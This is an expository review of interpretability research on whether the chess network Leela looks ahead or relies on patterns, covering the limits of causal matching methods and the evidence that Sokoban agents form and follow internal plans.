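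Jenner and colleagues used the same operation, but they designed their altered boards to spoil the winning move, and those boards did not supply another attack. The two-variable algorithm therefore predicts only that the knight move will lose support, and the checklist network predicts that too.

Even a perfect match would not show how the network arrives at *T*, because the algorithm specifies that *T* determines *F* but not what determines *T*. A network could match the algorithm if it had learned which squares tend to matter and which first moves go with them, without ever evaluating the position after the rook move. It would meet this report's definition of look-ahead but not its definition of planning. To support the claim that a network plans, researchers would need an algorithm with more variables (the opponent's reply, the resulting position and its value) and a successful match for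 each.

Leela departs from the two-variable algorithm in some positions. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer favours the right move but Leela outputs a different one. Probes could still decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves, and interfering with that information still lowered the right move's probability. So *T* was present and had its usual influence, but *F* was wrong. When the researchers shifted the activations away from safe play, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. An algorithm that predicts Leela's moves would need at least one more variable, for caution.

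### When the matching does the work

The definition doesn't limit how complicated the translation between activations and variables may be. Some freedom is reasonable, because trained networks tend to spread a piece of information over many neurons, and a translation that had to use whole neurons would often miss it. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. Researchers could not match the obvious algorithm to groups of the network's neurons, but they could after rotating the activations, which means describing them along a different set of axes.

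Finding that a network matches an algorithm is uninformative if the translation between them can be any reversible recoding of the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm that gives the right answers would then match every network that gives them. The two most important assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer and that every possible output is reachable from every layer.

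In the chess example, an unrestricted translation could identify position 2 from its activations, look up its best third move (queen to b7), and then write in whatever activations make the network play bishop to c6. The network and the algorithm would match perfectly, but the translation would supply the connection between the queen move and the bishop move, and the network might not contain that connection at all.

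Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, their most flexible translations reached over 80% agreement with a network with random parameters. They then tested language models on a task in which a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends with Kristi giving something to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". They matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models with 100% agreement, and also matched it to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

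Two further results suggest what is missing. When the team fitted the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low, so the translation had partly memorised its examples. When they allowed only linear translations, such as rotations, agreement stayed low in untrained models and rose roughly as the model learned the task. A good test should behave this way, though the researchers admit they have no formal justification for preferring linear translations.

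Linear translations do not remove the problem entirely. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear translation can link the neuron to this direction, and interventions will then appear to show that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". The researchers found false features of this kind in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

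A parasite feature can arise whenever one direction distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated one steers the output. Leela very probably has both for any given puzzle, since probes can decode the third move and something in the activations must favour the first. If someone reported a successful insertion based on a learned direction, a parasite feature would be the first thing to check for. This objection does not apply to Jenner and colleagues' patching, because they swapped everything stored on a particular square and did not fit a translation.

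### The older argument about rocks

Philosophers were debating what it takes for a physical system to run a program long before anyone looked inside a chess network. If it is enough that the system's states can be paired with the program's states, almost everything seems to run every program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system goes through the steps of every finite automaton (a simple abstract machine) that has no input or output. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) reports John Searle's version, that any sufficiently complex object can be described so that it counts as running any program.

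A rock can count as running a program if we are free to choose how to label its states. Suppose the program alternates between states A and B for four steps. The rock changes slightly from moment to moment, as its atoms move and its temperature drifts. If we label its condition at the first and third moments "A" and its condition at the second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the program. We could also label its condition at one moment "the best third move is rook to h4" and at the next "play knight to g6", and by the same reasoning the rock would count as looking ahead.

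David Chalmers replied that running a program requires the right causal structure. The pairing has to hold for what would have happened as well as for what did. If the best third move had been queen to b7, the rock would have had to go into the state labelled "play bishop to c6", and nothing about the rock ensures that. According to Geiger and colleagues, his account also treats a program's state as having several components. The physical system must divide into corresponding parts, and these parts must affect one another as the program specifies. An insertion experiment tests this requirement directly in a network by changing the part that stands for *T* and checking what happens to *F*.

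Causal structure answers the argument about rocks only if there is a limit on how states are defined. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Putnam also argued that the whole structure of what would have happened under other conditions can be matched, because one can define the states freely, including as long lists of alternatives. The 2025 theorem about networks makes much the same point with a proof and working code. Its translations pass the causal test on every intervention of the permitted kind because nothing limits how they define the states. Geiger and colleagues therefore define running an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations, and they suggest judging the choice of class by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict.

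### More than one explanation can fit

Even with a strict limit on the translation, several algorithms may still fit the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could search the possible explanations by computer. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

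The researchers tried two candidate algorithms on this network and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different versions. Working in the other direction, they found 85 parts of the network that could do the task alone, and each could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Across many networks of this type, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid match. The number of matches grew quickly with the size of the network, but fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once (up to about four). That is mildly encouraging for Leela, which has to rank moves in many different positions, but nobody has shown that the problem goes away in large networks.

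It's not obvious how much it matters whether a network has a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need one. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition, since biologists describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells and molecules without having to choose between them. But those descriptions are compatible, whereas "Leela uses the future rook move" contradicts "Leela only checks whether a rook can use h4".

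If many algorithms fit the evidence about Leela, and all of them use a future move to choose the first move, then Leela looks ahead, even if no one can tell which algorithm it runs. The claim of look-ahead is in doubt only if an algorithm without that step fits equally well.

### What would make "Leela looks ahead" false

With no limits on the matching, "Leela looks ahead" could not be false, and it would be equally true of a network with random parameters. Four restrictions change that:

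- Researchers name in advance the activations that stand for the future move. If they have to search for them, they allow only simple translations, and they test these on moves and squares that played no part in the fitting.
- The same procedure fails on an untrained copy of the network, and with placebo variables such as a legal third move that leads nowhere.
- The algorithm has to predict which first move the network will play after an insertion, since almost any damage can make the correct move less likely.
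- A rival algorithm that uses patterns, with no variable for the future move, gets the same tests and does worse.

Under these conditions, the claim could fail if inserting the queen move lowered the probability of the knight move without raising that of the bishop move, or if a placebo worked just as well, as it did with the pins.

The existing chess experiments meet some of these conditions. Jenner and colleagues guessed beforehand that Leela would store future moves on the squares where they start or land. Only the landing squares mattered much, so half of the guess was wrong, which shows that the test could have refuted all of it. They also checked the probe against an untrained copy of Leela.

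No one has yet shown that inserting a third move into Leela's activations makes Leela play the first move that suits it. Jenner told Filan that attempts to do this had not succeeded, but that is only slight evidence against look-ahead, because the rest of the network may not use the direction from which a probe can best decode a move.

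## Do the moves come from look-ahead or from recognised patterns?

The best-argued alternative to look-ahead comes from a chess player who posts on the forum LessWrong as p.b. In a 2024 exchange with Jenner, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, p.b. accepted the results of the chess experiments but disputed that they show look-ahead. In p.b.'s view, Leela recognises multi-move patterns, which include conditions on squares that matter only later in the line.

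### How a pattern acquires its conditions

p.b. explains how a network could learn to solve the knight puzzle without calculating anything. Early in training it picks up that knight to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At this stage it sometimes plays the sacrifice when it doesn't work. Training then corrects the mistakes, one exception at a time. The sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, and it fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4. After enough corrections the network has a long list of conditions, several of them about h4 and h6, and it gets this sacrifice right nearly every time.

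Like the checklist network, such a network would produce the patching results, because its choice of the knight move depends on what it stores on h4. p.b. therefore thinks these methods cannot separate the two explanations even in principle. Any network that solves the puzzle must have the information somewhere, and the disagreement is about how the information got there.

The two kinds of network should differ on cases that training did not cover. Suppose that in the training games no piece ever blocked this particular checkmate. The pattern network may have perfectly good general machinery for working out where a bishop can go, but it has never learned that the bishop matters here, so it plays the losing sacrifice. A network that looks ahead would follow the line to the position after rook to h4 and find the block. (By "look-ahead" p.b. means reaching future positions and assessing them.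 That is closer to planning than to the minimal look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues claim.)

Jenner replied that he saw no clear boundary. A network could learn the sacrifice only for these exact squares, or also recognise its mirror image on the other side of the board. It could learn that the black pawn on h7 is in effect pinned, because capturing with it opens the file to the king, whichever white piece lands on g6. Similarly, a network that has seen the bishop block a rook on h4 might also handle a rook on h3, a rook anywhere on the h-file, or any rook checkmate. Each step is a slightly broader pattern, and enough steps lead to something like a general algorithm. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

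To p.b., everything on Jenner's list was still pattern recognition, however broad. p.b. saw look-ahead as the ability to see what is there, which gives near-certainty even about combinations the player has never seen. At this point both suspected they were talking past each other.

### A test on composed problems

p.b. later found a way to test part of this with Leela's value output. If Leela picks the first move of a mating combination because it has computed the mate, it should also rate the position as winning. If it picks the move because the move fits a pattern, its estimate might stay lukewarm.

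The test used chess problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. People compose these positions as puzzles, and they look rather unlike positions from ordinary games, so patterns learned from games should help less. p.b. collected 193,704 problems, removed those with invented rules, and checked the solutions with the chess engine Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White is so far ahead that several moves win, and the difficulty is finding the fastest win, which Leela was never trained to do. Only 1,895 had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were forced mates in fewer than ten White moves.

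Leela's top choice was the correct first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. Overall, it solved longer mates more often than short ones. Its predicted chance of winning averaged around 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30% on those it missed. Even among the solved problems, the predicted chance fell to about zero when White was far enough behind in material, whereas a person who had found a forced mate would ignore the material deficit.

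p.b. concluded that Leela adds up tactical motifs into a general sense of a position's potential, without working out the combination. The results would also fit a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally contributes, as p.b. acknowledged, but p.b. considered it ruled out that calculation accounts for a substantial part of Leela's success at puzzles.

Leela finds the first moves of longer mates at least as often as those of shorter ones. A mate in four takes seven moves, counting both players' moves, and seven is the furthest ahead that Cruz found any signal in Leela. A mate in eight takes fifteen. If Cruz is roughly right about the limit, Leela cannot be looking ahead to the end of the longer mates, so it must be finding their first moves in some other way, which evidently works very well.

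The same finding proves less for the short mates. p.b. suggests that short problems probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer moves in which to do something beautiful. Length and trickiness therefore change together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

Jenner's explanation was that the problems are so hard that Leela mostly doesn't "know what's going on", and that it gets many first moves right partly by luck, because the move looks natural for reasons unrelated to why it wins. To exclude such cases, his team had discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker network found the first move. p.b. had considered a similar filter, but expected people to object that it would select the problems that transformers are bad at.

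A lucky guess of this kind also comes from patterns, so Jenner in effect conceded most of the composed problems to pattern recognition and defended look-ahead on the filtered puzzles. He also thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and he expected that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. But he rejected the claim that look-ahead had been "ruled out". He placed Leela far from both ends of a scale that runs from a literal look-up table to a brute-force tree search with no rules of thumb.

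### What each observation is worth

An observation favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was more likely under the first. In terms of odds,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{look-ahead})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{patterns only})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The numbers in the following table are invented to illustrate the method. The last row describes an experiment that p.b. proposed.

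| Observation | Probability if Leela looks ahead | Probability if it only uses patterns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting h4 makes the knight move less likely | 90% | 80% | 1.125 |
| Predicted winning chances stay near 40% on solved problems | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |
| The network recognises a mate of a kind that it never saw labelled as mate | 70% | 10% | 7 |

Someone who initially gives look-ahead a 50% probability would raise it only to 53% after the first observation, then lower it to 27% after the second. The proposed experiment would then raise it to 72% if it succeeded or lower it to 11% if it failed.

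Jenner's reply amounts to changing one entry. If Leela guesses most of these first moves, then lukewarm estimates are unsurprising even for a network that looks ahead in other positions. Raising that 20% to 50% would leave our imaginary reader at 48% after two observations, almost where they began. (Multiplying ratios like this assumes that the observations are independent under each hypothesis. It also leaves out the possibility of a mixture.)

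The proposed experiment would train a network to choose a move and to predict whether the position is a forced mate. The researchers would remove one tactical motif from the training data for the second task only, so the network would still learn the right moves in positions with that motif. If it looks ahead, it could follow those moves to the mate, whereas if it relies on patterns, it would not have learned that the motif leads to mate.

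Jenner expected a network to succeed despite the loss of a very narrow motif, but was much less sure about a broad one such as all back-rank mates (in which a rook or queen mates a king on the edge of the board, usually hemmed in by its own pawns). He also pointed out that the two outputs might share most of the network, which would make success more likely for a reason unrelated to their dispute. The ratio would therefore be well below 7 for a narrow motif.

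p.b. also suggested training Leela further on helpmates, problems in which the two players cooperate to get one king mated. The pieces move as usual but the aims change, so a general ability to look ahead should carry over while most patterns of good play become useless. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of things closer to pattern recognition. If so, both of them predict quick learning, and quick learning would tell us little.

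Jenner's best evidence for look-ahead was that one attention head, L12H12, carries information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier moves in a wide range of positions. If the network had only learned separate patterns, there would be no obvious reason for them to share a mechanism. Cruz found that different heads matter in lines with and without checkmate, which is some evidence for separate patterns.

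### Positions unlike the training data

If what matters is how a network handles unfamiliar cases, researchers can also test this by looking only at its moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to imitate Stockfish's choice of move. They first removed the training positions in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. This removed about 2.5 million of some 528 million positions. They then tested the network on positions of the kind they had removed. Unlike Leela, the network has no software that removes illegal moves, so it has to choose legal moves without that help.

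Its moves were always legal in familiar positions and 99.6% legal in unfamiliar puzzles, where every illegal move involved a pinned piece. The researchers also built some unrealistic boards with up to four rooks and fifteen knights for White, and about 90% of its moves there were legal. The quality of its moves varied more. It found the whole solution in 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 58.8% of the familiar ones, but on the boards full of knights it matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time.

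The team also had it play two variants. Chess960 shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on the back rank. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. Its rating relative to each of the five engines was between 224 and 253 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. It came last at Horde, against a version of Stockfish adapted for variants. On Lichess, where it also met human opponents, its ratings for standard chess and Chess960 were almost the same (1550 and 1571), but its rating for Horde was only 1178. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the shuffle hurts human players too, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way from any starting position.

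Following the rules doesn't require look-ahead, because a move's legality depends on the present board. But the result is evidence against the crudest version of the pattern hypothesis, in which a network stores rigid templates, because this network applies what it learned to combinations of pieces that weren't in its training data. The small drop in performance on unfamiliar puzzles is also evidence against that version, though an extra queen in a far corner may not change the relevant pattern.

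The drop in Chess960 is roughly what p.b. would predict, but it is weak evidence against look-ahead. A network that looks ahead still has to evaluate the positions it reaches, and this one learned to do that from standard games. Horde is an even worse test because Black has to pursue a goal that never appeared in training, although the network still won 76 of its 250 games as Black. The tests also measured only behaviour, in a different network from Leela, so they don't show whether this network contains the mechanism that Jenner and colleagues found.

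### Simple steps can add up to planning

Some of the dispute rests on an assumption that heuristics (rules of thumb) and planning exclude each other. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) rejects this in a footnote to his definition of planning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He writes that even the most complicated thinking is built from many far simpler steps, or "if-thens", so a behaviour built out of heuristics could still resemble his standard example of planning, a person organising a trip from New York to San Francisco.

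Leela's external search looks ahead, even though it consists of simple instructions, such as following the move with the highest score. So if researchers broke Leela's network down into thousands of rules about rooks and open files, that would not show that the network only matches patterns.

This removes one quick argument against look-ahead, but it doesn't answer p.b.'s objection that the steps in Leela don't combine in new ways when the position requires it. Carlsmith also makes flexibility part of the comparison. He counts a system as a planner if it comes close enough to using a model of the world to choose actions that we can predict its behaviour on that basis. Someone who applied this test to the composed problems would predict that Leela rates a position as won when it finds the first move of a forced mate, and that prediction would often be wrong.

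### Right moves that Leela drops

Sandmann and colleagues found that look-ahead and heuristics can also coexist while disagreeing. They used a technique called the logit lens to find the move Leela would choose if it stopped after a given layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result through the policy head. The truncated networks get stronger with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament among them, the version that stopped after layer 10 was rated 1082, the one that stopped just before the final layer was rated 1670, and the full network was rated 2268.

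Forgotten puzzles, in which the right move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not at the end, are fairly common. The team found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, using the same filters for both. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

In one example, Black can win by giving up a rook with a capture on g4. The capture has a probability of 88% after layer 10 and 61% just before the final layer, but only 12% in the final output. Leela's top move is instead a rook check on f1, which keeps Black's material but leaves the game about level. The solution involves a sacrifice, as it does here, in 87% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

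The team also tested whether look-ahead found these solutions in the first place. They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. Of the forgotten puzzles they could test this way, 85.9% passed. Cutting the one connection in head L12H12 from the third move's square to the first move's displaced the right move in 29.9% of the puzzles tested, while cutting all the head's other connections displaced it in 9.8%. Cutting the matching connection in a second head as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, because the information may also travel by other routes.

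Not every solution that appears in a middle layer comes from calculation. Leela's early layers favour captures, and most of the solutions are captures. In one forgotten mate in two, the right move, a queen capture on b1, already has a probability of 63% after the first layer, which is very little computation for finding a mate. Some of these solutions must have ranked first for the wrong reasons, like the lucky guesses that Jenner saw in the composed problems.

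The team identified look-ahead using the same methods that p.b. thinks cannot distinguish it from multi-move patterns. They showed that the mechanism Jenner and colleagues found also operates when Leela makes a mistake. It remains unclear whether the final layers override a calculated line or a recognised pattern.

The forgotten mates fit badly with look-ahead in p.b.'s demanding sense. Once a search finds a forced mate, no concern about safety can outweigh it. In Leela, information about a coming mate seems to be one of several influences on the choice of move, with limited weight.

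Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the newer network BT4. White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's own pawn on g2, which seems to have no bearing on the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. Switching off the internal feature that registers this pawn had almost the same effect. They concluded that BT4 had given too much weight to defence. This is a single position, but their diagnosis closely resembles Sandmann and colleagues' diagnosis of Leela.

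### A learned preference for safe play

To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed the hand-written formulas that an old version of Stockfish used to score such things as king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated how much its favoured moves would change each score on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here *c* is the score, *s* is the present position, *s*ₘ is the position after move *m*, and *π* is the probability that layer *ℓ* gives the move. If a layer gives 60% to a move that adds 10 points of king safety and 40% to one that removes 20 points, its preference is 6 − 8 = −2, a slight leaning towards risk. Across 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the early and middle layers favoured attack, while the late layers increasingly favoured protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's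 threats.

The team then tried to reverse this. They calculated the direction in Leela's activations that most increases its preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the other way just before the final layer. They chose the strength of the push on 10,000 general puzzles, where it raised Leela's solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed without the push, and failed 129 it had solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

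This is good evidence that a preference for safety suppresses the right moves, but weaker evidence that Leela had worked those moves out. In 98% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that makes Leela more aggressive will produce many right answers, whether or not Leela calculated them. Among the general puzzles, the push solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those in which the right move had never ranked first after any layer. An earlier appearance of the right move therefore makes a real difference, but aggression alone is evidently enough to solve some puzzles.

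Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their safety scores merely stand in for types of move. Scores that tracked captures, checks and sacrifices more closely did tend to work better for steering, but three of the four safety scores worked better than this trend predicted. The team does not yet know how the network implements the preference.

Leela was trained to predict the results of a search, not to solve puzzles, but that search solves nearly all the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran it on each one, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have received the solution as its target, so its training targets don't explain the failure. The network seems to have learned a preference that suits ordinary games and to apply it where it doesn't fit.

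The final layer still helps far more than it hurts. It raises Leela's tournament rating from 1670 to 2268, and without it Leela would solve only 76.7% of the puzzles it now solves. Since most sacrifices in ordinary positions presumably lose, a bias against them may help a network whose look-ahead is unreliable.

### What the value output says before and after the move

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move Leela chooses. This may seem to refute p.b., but it does not by itself show that Leela had detected the win all along.

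But the researchers got this figure by making each move on the board and running the network again on the new position, so they supplied a step of look-ahead themselves. p.b. read the value output at the original position, before any move, and Sandmann and colleagues found much the same there as p.b. had. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimate of its winning chance averaged 21.6% before the move and 75.6% after the right one. In the puzzle with the rook capture on g4, the estimate rose from 4.5% to 97.9%. Leela can recognise a win once the first move is on the board and still miss it one move earlier, as one would expect of a network that relies heavily on patterns.

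The researchers also worked out what the value output is estimating. If it forecasts the result of Leela's own style of play, it should equal the average value of the positions that Leela's moves lead to, weighted by the probability of each move:

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

In the forgotten puzzles, the right move has an average probability of 16.9% and wins about 75.7% of the time by Leela's estimate, so it contributes 12.8 percentage points. All the other moves together add about 10. The total of 23.0% is close to the 21.6% that the network outputs directly.

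This makes p.b.'s 40% figure somewhat weaker evidence. Suppose Leela assigns the winning move a probability of 45%, and forecasts an 80% chance of winning after that move but only 10% after any other. Its forecast for the current position would be 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 10%, or about 42%, even though its top move is correct and its forecast after that move is high. A moderate forecast may therefore mean only that Leela's probabilities are spread across several moves. This doesn't so easily explain why the forecasts did not depend on the length of the mate, or why they fell sharply when White was behind in material.

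Jenner had also guessed that p.b.'s results reflected the difficulty of the problems, and that Leela's moves and evaluations would agree better elsewhere. Later figures support this guess. In the puzzles Leela solves, its average forecast of its winning chance before the move is 63.0%, about 41 points higher than in the forgotten ones. In p.b.'s problems, the gap between solved and unsolved mates was about 10 points. Some of the 41-point gap comes from how the puzzles were selected, because Leela typically gives the right move a probability of around 80% in the solved set and 16% in the forgotten set, and its forecast follows those probabilities.

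### When does Leela reason its way to a move?

p.b. and Jenner both allow for a mixture, and the later evidence fits one. Patterns probably supply most of Leela's strength, and in some positions information about future moves tips the choice. "Leela reasons its way to its moves" is then false as a general description, even for someone who, like Jenner and colleagues, counts look-ahead as reasoning. It could still be true of particular moves.

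A move is stronger evidence of reasoning if Leela would not have played it without the look-ahead. This is probably true in some of the filtered puzzles, which are the best candidates for reasoning. In many ordinary positions, Leela would probably have played the same move anyway, so the move is poor evidence of reasoning even if some look-ahead took place. In the forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead supports one move but Leela plays another, so Leela did not reason its way to the move it played, even if it had computed a good reason for a better one. The quality of a move therefore doesn't show whether look-ahead took place or whether it produced the move. Nobody has measured how often each of these cases occurs in ordinary games.

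Heuristics in the network are not in themselves evidence against look-ahead, because any practical search needs them. Leela's external search uses the network's policy output to suggest moves and its value output to judge the resulting positions. Patterns inside the network could do the same two things as part of look-ahead. They could also replace look-ahead by selecting the first move directly, without evaluating where it leads. In most positions, researchers cannot yet tell which of these Leela's patterns are doing.

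## What would count as planning, and do Sokoban networks do it?

Planning requires more than look-ahead, and nobody has shown that Leela plans. The evidence is much better for a smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, partly because researchers have inserted a different plan into it and made it carry that plan out.

### Planning without a world model

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns from rewards. Researchers sometimes use "planning" to mean practising on simulated experience during training. More often, they mean decision-time planning, in which an agent that is about to act predicts what would follow from various actions, evaluates the results, and chooses. Only decision-time planning matters here.

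Traditionally, decision-time planning involves a world model, a component that predicts what state an action will lead to. Programmers gave AlphaZero the rules of chess as its model. Its successor MuZero learned a model and ran a hand-written tree search on it. A model-free agent has no such component. Its network turns observations into actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. If planning requires an explicit world model, a model-free agent cannot plan, whatever happens inside its network.

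Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, suspected that this definition excludes too much. They raised the case of a deep network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. (Leela's training on the results of a tree search has a similar aim.) They judged planning by behaviour instead, expecting a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

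The dispute between p.b. and Jenner shows that such a question is hard to settle from behaviour alone. Leela can't be tested by giving it extra thinking time, because it uses the same amount of computation on every position.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, returned to what happens inside the network, but without requiring an explicit model. On their account, an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

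- It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

(None of these requires the agent to be committed to its plan, which some philosophers consider essential.)

One could object that this makes the concept too broad. With an explicit model, a researcher can easily check the second condition by entering any sequence of actions and reading the predicted result. Without one, almost anything might count as predicting consequences. For example, Leela's value output forecasts the game's result from the current position, but that forecast need not involve any particular sequence of moves.

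The condition is still demanding if the prediction has to be about the plan being considered. If someone puts a wall across the planned route, the agent's evaluation of that route should change, and so should its plan. An agent that passes this test has what the world model was meant to provide. Also requiring a separate component would make planning depend on how engineers divided up the program. Dropping that requirement does, however, make planning harder to demonstrate.

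### A game of pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push one box at a time but cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area. The agent loses a little reward at every step, gains some for each box it pushes onto a target, and gets a large bonus for finishing the level.

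Guez and colleagues built a model-free agent for such problems, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its usual version has three layers. Like Leela, it keeps separate activations for every square of the board, with 32 per square in each layer. The network is recurrent, meaning it feeds its activations back into itself. It runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries the activations over to the next move.

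After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and an agent built to run simulations with a learned world model solved 84%. The researchers also made trained DRC agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels. The agents solved about 5% more levels, even though the board did not change and they received no new information while they waited.

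We would expect this behavior from a planner, but it could also come from complicated rules of thumb that benefit from a few more rounds of computation. Bush and colleagues therefore trained their own DRC agent and examined its internals.

### Arrows on the board

They guessed that the network would store its plan as a kind of map, and defined two concepts that apply to each square separately. The first is whether the player will step onto the square again, and from which direction. The second is whether a box will be pushed off the square, and in which direction. Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. Arrows drawn on the board for these values show the routes the player and the boxes will take.

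The correct labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the level. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict them from the network's activations, and trained the same kind of probe on the raw board for comparison. Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe could be right most of the time without finding any route. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of real arrows that the probe finds, and has a maximum of 1.

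Probes that predicted the directions of box pushes from a square and its neighbours scored 0.93 to 0.94 when they read the network's second layer, and 0.40 to 0.42 when they read the raw board. Probes that read only the square's own 32 activations scored 0.91 to 0.93, so the network seems to store each push direction at the square it applies to. An untrained network would be harder to beat than the raw board, because it also mixes information between squares. But probes on early versions of the agent did worse, so training must have supplied much of the information.

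The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of upcoming actions, up to ten steps ahead. Probes for this list had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, but did only a little better than probes on the raw board.

The decoded arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grow forward from a box, others grow backward from a target, and the two may meet in the middle. Several can grow at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which is efficient when both the start and the goal are known.

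Routes also change in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, the first decoded plan sends a box down a short corridor, where it would cut the player off from another box. A few rounds of computation later, the plan sends the box by a longer route. In other levels, the plan first sends two boxes to the same target, then redirects one of them.

These examples come from levels the researchers designed by hand, so they cannot show how often such corrections happen. They also don't show why the plan changed. Tests on levels unlike anything in training are more persuasive. When a new wall appeared across a planned route partway through a level, the network formed another route in all five published examples. When a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, it changed its plan in only three of five. It even formed routes on boards with no player. These results are close to the kind of evidence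 p.b. wanted from Leela.

### Giving the agent a different plan

To test whether the plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same place. The agent normally takes the short one. To steer it onto the long one, the researchers altered its activations as it played, using the directions their probes had learned. They added the direction for "never" on the squares of the short route and, on the first square of the long route, the direction for the arrow pointing along it. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

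They did this separately for the player's route and a box's route, with 200 levels of each type. For comparison, they repeated it with random directions of similar size.

| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, learned direction | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned direction | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
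| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes succeed surprisingly often, presumably because an agent driven off the short route has only one other way to go, but the learned directions do far better. They mark only the first square of the long route, and the network fills in the rest. Nobody has managed to insert a future move into Leela in this way.

Another set of levels had a trap. The player starts close to a box it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks a corridor that has another box at the end. Without help, the agent fell into the trap in all 200 levels. Adding a single arrow, such as one that takes the player into the corridor, let it solve levels it had failed. Random damage seldom makes a network better at a puzzle, so this is particularly good evidence that the arrows work as a plan.

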